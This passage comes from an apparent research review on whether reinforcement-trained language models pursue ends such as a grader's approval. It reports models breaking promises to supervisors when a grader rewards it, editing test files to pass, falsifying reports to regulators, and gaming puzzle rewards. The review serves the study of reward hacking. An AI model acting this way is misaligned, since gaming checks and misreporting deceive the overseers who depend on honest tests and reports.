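The late checkpoint broke its promise 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader would reward breaking it, and kept it 91 percent of the time when it believed the grader would reward keeping it. A routine of always finishing the task would have produced a high rate of broken promises under both beliefs, and a routine of keeping promises would have produced a low rate under both. The model's behavior changed with its beliefs while its target, the grader's reward, stayed the same, which indicates that it was pursuing an end.

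Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as in the first column. Telling it that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty therefore made little difference, but telling it that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped it from breaking promises. In one transcript, the model recalled the leadership's view that breaking a commitment is always a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, made the promise and broke it.

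Both of the early checkpoint's rates were well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general, regardless of who favored it. They repeated the experiment with a task in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to regulators, and again found a small difference early in training and a large one late.

The change also shows in outcome entropy across the two beliefs. In the formula H(O) = H(O|X) + I(O;X), let X be the belief about the grader and O whether the model breaks its promise. With the two beliefs equally likely, the rates above give:

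| Checkpoint | Uncertainty once the belief is known (bits) | Information from the belief (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Late | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The late checkpoint was more predictable under each belief, but its total outcome entropy was higher. Its rate of promise-breaking, pooled over both beliefs, was 48 percent, which could easily be mistaken for indecision. The evidence that it pursues an end is the connection between belief and outcome, shown in the second column.

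### Training that rewards cheating

Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, supplied Højmark and colleagues with an outside test. Redwood had used RLVR to train gpt-oss-120b and another open model, Kimi K2.5, on programming problems whose test files the models could edit. Both models learned to cheat by changing the tests.

On short Python problems, Højmark and colleagues measured how much more often each model wrote comprehensions when the grader, rather than another party, preferred them. For gpt-oss-120b, the average difference rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. These results fit an earlier observation by Redwood's researchers that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster.

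A narrow habit of editing test files would not change how a model builds lists, and the invented documents never mention this kind of cheating, so the training seems to have produced a more general tendency to do what the grader rewards. The comparison is close to a direct test of the effect of reinforcement learning, since each pair of models shares a starting point. But this training rewarded solutions that no developer would want, and a run with sound tests might have a weaker effect.

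In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its own payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and the model learned to defect. Afterward it was more selfish in other tests, including the dictator game, in which one player decides alone how to split a sum of money. The model might have acquired a new end or just a habit of picking the selfish option. To tell which, the researchers would have to make the usual selfish choice less profitable and see whether the model switched.

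### Other explanations for the grader's pull

The late o3 checkpoint mentioned the invented documents more often in its reasoning, so it might have followed the grader more because it remembered them better. But all the checkpoints recalled the grader's preferences almost perfectly when asked directly. The effect still grew when Højmark and colleagues counted only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. This second check is weak, because in ten of the task sets it left at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's answers.

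A harder problem is explaining why the checkpoints, when they mentioned anyone's preferences while coding, nearly always mentioned the grader's. They may have been seeking the grader's approval. But they may also associate coding more with graders than with users or executives, in which case they could adopt the grader's style without seeking approval. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing the grader's preferences against Python's official style guide, which is just as closely tied to coding, but haven't run the experiment. The association with coding is a weaker explanation for the honesty results, because the conflict there is over a promise to a supervisor.

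A simpler version of the experiment gave a different result. When the prompt stated what each party preferred, both the early and late checkpoints leaned toward the grader, but the late one leaned no further than the early one, and on many comparisons it leaned less. Højmark and colleagues think that an open conflict between named parties can look like a test, and that some models then choose whatever they expect the evaluator to want. The late checkpoint was also generally worse at following instructions in prompts.

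They distrust the prompt version partly because it didn't show the rise in reward-seeking they expected. That reason is weak by itself, since the experiment was supposed to establish that rise. The results on Redwood's models are a better reason to trust the fine-tuning version, because they knew independently which of those models had learned to cheat.

All the o3 results come from a single training run, and most of the tasks are short. Fine-tuning on thousands of documents may also change a model in ways unrelated to the intended belief. Random variation is probably a smaller problem. When Højmark and colleagues repeated one setting five times with an earlier procedure and a smaller model, the results stayed within about 6 points of one another, although the five sets of documents overlapped heavily.

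### What exactly the model is after

Even if the late checkpoint pursues the grader's approval, that approval may be a goal in itself or a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to the model. Højmark and colleagues call the first kind of reward-seeking terminal and the second instrumental, and their method can't distinguish them. Approval counts as an end in both cases under the definition used here. The two kinds would lead to different behavior if approval stopped serving the further purpose, because an instrumental reward-seeker would then have no reason to keep seeking it.

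Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes other ends close to reward-seeking. A model might pursue a high reward for the whole task, strong reinforcement of each individual action, or deployment regardless of its reward. Any of these could lead a model to write the kind of quotation marks the grader favors. Højmark and colleagues also compared only four parties, so something they left out, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence the model more than the grader does.

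The tendency may depend on the setting too. A model might attend to the grader when it writes code, because most of its reinforcement learning was on code, and to the user's satisfaction in ordinary conversation. So the evidence applies to the late o3 checkpoint on these tasks, and it doesn't show that the model pursues the same end in every setting.

It also doesn't show how far the model would go, because choosing between loops and comprehensions only takes a switch between two familiar options. According to the earlier table of predictions, a model with a fixed end also finds another route when its usual one is blocked, and stops once the outcome is secure. One could test the second prediction by telling a copy of the model that the grader has already given its work full marks and can't revise them. If the copy kept following the grader's style on that piece of work, this would look more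 like a habit of obeying graders than a pursuit of reward.

### How fully a model uses its abilities for a given goal

A model can have a goal and still not try very hard to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured this kind of effort by comparing what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

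R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R_c is the estimated result if the model fully used its abilities. A weak model can get a perfect score of 1 if it fully uses the abilities it has.

In one task, a model has to pick two blocks out of three to five and stack them into the tallest possible tower. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimeters high. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement is off by about 10 percent. Everitt and colleagues tested separately how accurately each model could measure a block, then used simulations to work out how tall its towers would be if it made full use of that ability. Suppose random towers average 15 centimeters, the simulated towers 16.8, and the model's actual towers 16.2. The model has gained 1.2 of a possible 1.8 centimeters over random, so its score is 0.67.

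Most of the eight models tested, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not use their abilities fully. All eight took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, noted that it should probably measure again, but went ahead without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full effort. The models ranked in much the same order on different tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

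In one task, the model had to build a tower of 15 blocks, but the tower collapsed at a certain height, and the model could then rebuild it or give up. Except for the Gemini models, those that scored higher on the main tasks also rebuilt more. But rebuilding by the same method shows persistence rather than a change of means, and habit can also produce persistence.

Low entropy can be mistaken for effort. When the only task was to estimate a block's height, Everitt and colleagues also treated the number of measurements as a sign of determination. Weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop and kept requesting the same measurement, so a simple count would have made them look very determined.

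The tests used models from early 2025 and left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies. Agents that now finish day-long software tasks would probably score higher. The experiment also can't show what reinforcement learning contributed, because it didn't compare the models with earlier checkpoints. Since it measured only effort toward the goal in the prompt, a low score could mean a model was pursuing something else, such as a short answer.

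### No joint measurement of entropy and ends

No published study appears to have measured both entropy and the ends a model pursues on the same checkpoints. Højmark and colleagues followed one such end through training but didn't track token entropy. Jin and colleagues tracked entropy, diversity, confidence and accuracy, but didn't test what their models pursued.

Some work comes close to testing for ends by measuring the variety of outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) took 256 answers to each question from two small Qwen models, grouped them by final result and calculated the entropy over the groups. This entropy fell after RLVR at every level of difficulty, even on questions the base model had almost never solved. On hard questions, the trained models often settled on a wrong answer. The study directly measured narrower outcomes, but each figure describes a single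 prompt, so it can't test whether a model pursues an end.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail consistently or at random. They split a model's error into bias, which stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which doesn't:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose two models are asked to write a program that should pass two tests. The first model's programs always pass the first test and fail the second, while the second model's programs pass each test half the time. Both models have an average squared error of 0.5, but the first model's error is all bias, and the second's is half bias and half variance. In several reasoning models, variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that led to longer reasoning and on tasks that took more actions.

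Hägele and colleagues interpret bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong objective, and conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their finding counts against the idea that every failure serves one fixed goal. But bias alone isn't evidence of a goal, because a model that always makes the same arithmetic mistake is also biased. High variance doesn't rule out a goal either. In the honesty experiment, someone who pooled the late o3 checkpoint's results without knowing its beliefs would have found almost the maximum variance possible for a yes-or-no outcome.

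Çağatan and Zhao came closest to changing entropy and measuring what a model pursues. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters directly on their grid puzzles. The models received one reward, while a hidden score measured what the designers wanted. Training raised the visible reward but did not improve the hidden score, and sometimes lowered it. The models were capable enough to find a rewarding strategy early, and they settled on it before they discovered a safer one.

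Adjusting the entropy term in the training objective didn't solve the problem, so low entropy alone can't explain it. But a growing gap between the two scores doesn't establish that the model pursues the visible reward. In one of the puzzles, an agent is supposed to sail around a circuit and gets points for crossing certain tiles. GPT-5-mini, tested without further training, kept stepping on and off the same tile to collect points. It might have been pursuing the points or just been stuck. One could find out by making that tile worthless and seeing whether the model moved to another.

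Researchers could combine existing methods by training two copies of a model on programming problems, letting entropy collapse in one and holding it near its starting level in the other, as Jin and colleagues did in mathematics. At several checkpoints they would measure token entropy, count solution methods and use pairs of invented documents to test the grader's influence. If that influence rose equally in both copies, reward-seeking would not depend on low entropy. If it rose only in the copy whose entropy had collapsed, the collapse might be part of the cause.

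The researchers would have to measure entropy before fine-tuning the copies on any documents, because fine-tuning changes it. They should also measure it on the same tasks they use to test for reward-seeking. Jin and colleagues found that a model's uncertainty about the text of prompts fell faster for problems like those in its training than for others, so entropy on one kind of task may be a poor guide to entropy on another. The model would need to be capable enough to connect documents about graders with its own situation. If a small model showed no effect, it could be because it doesn't pursue reward or because it never made that connection.
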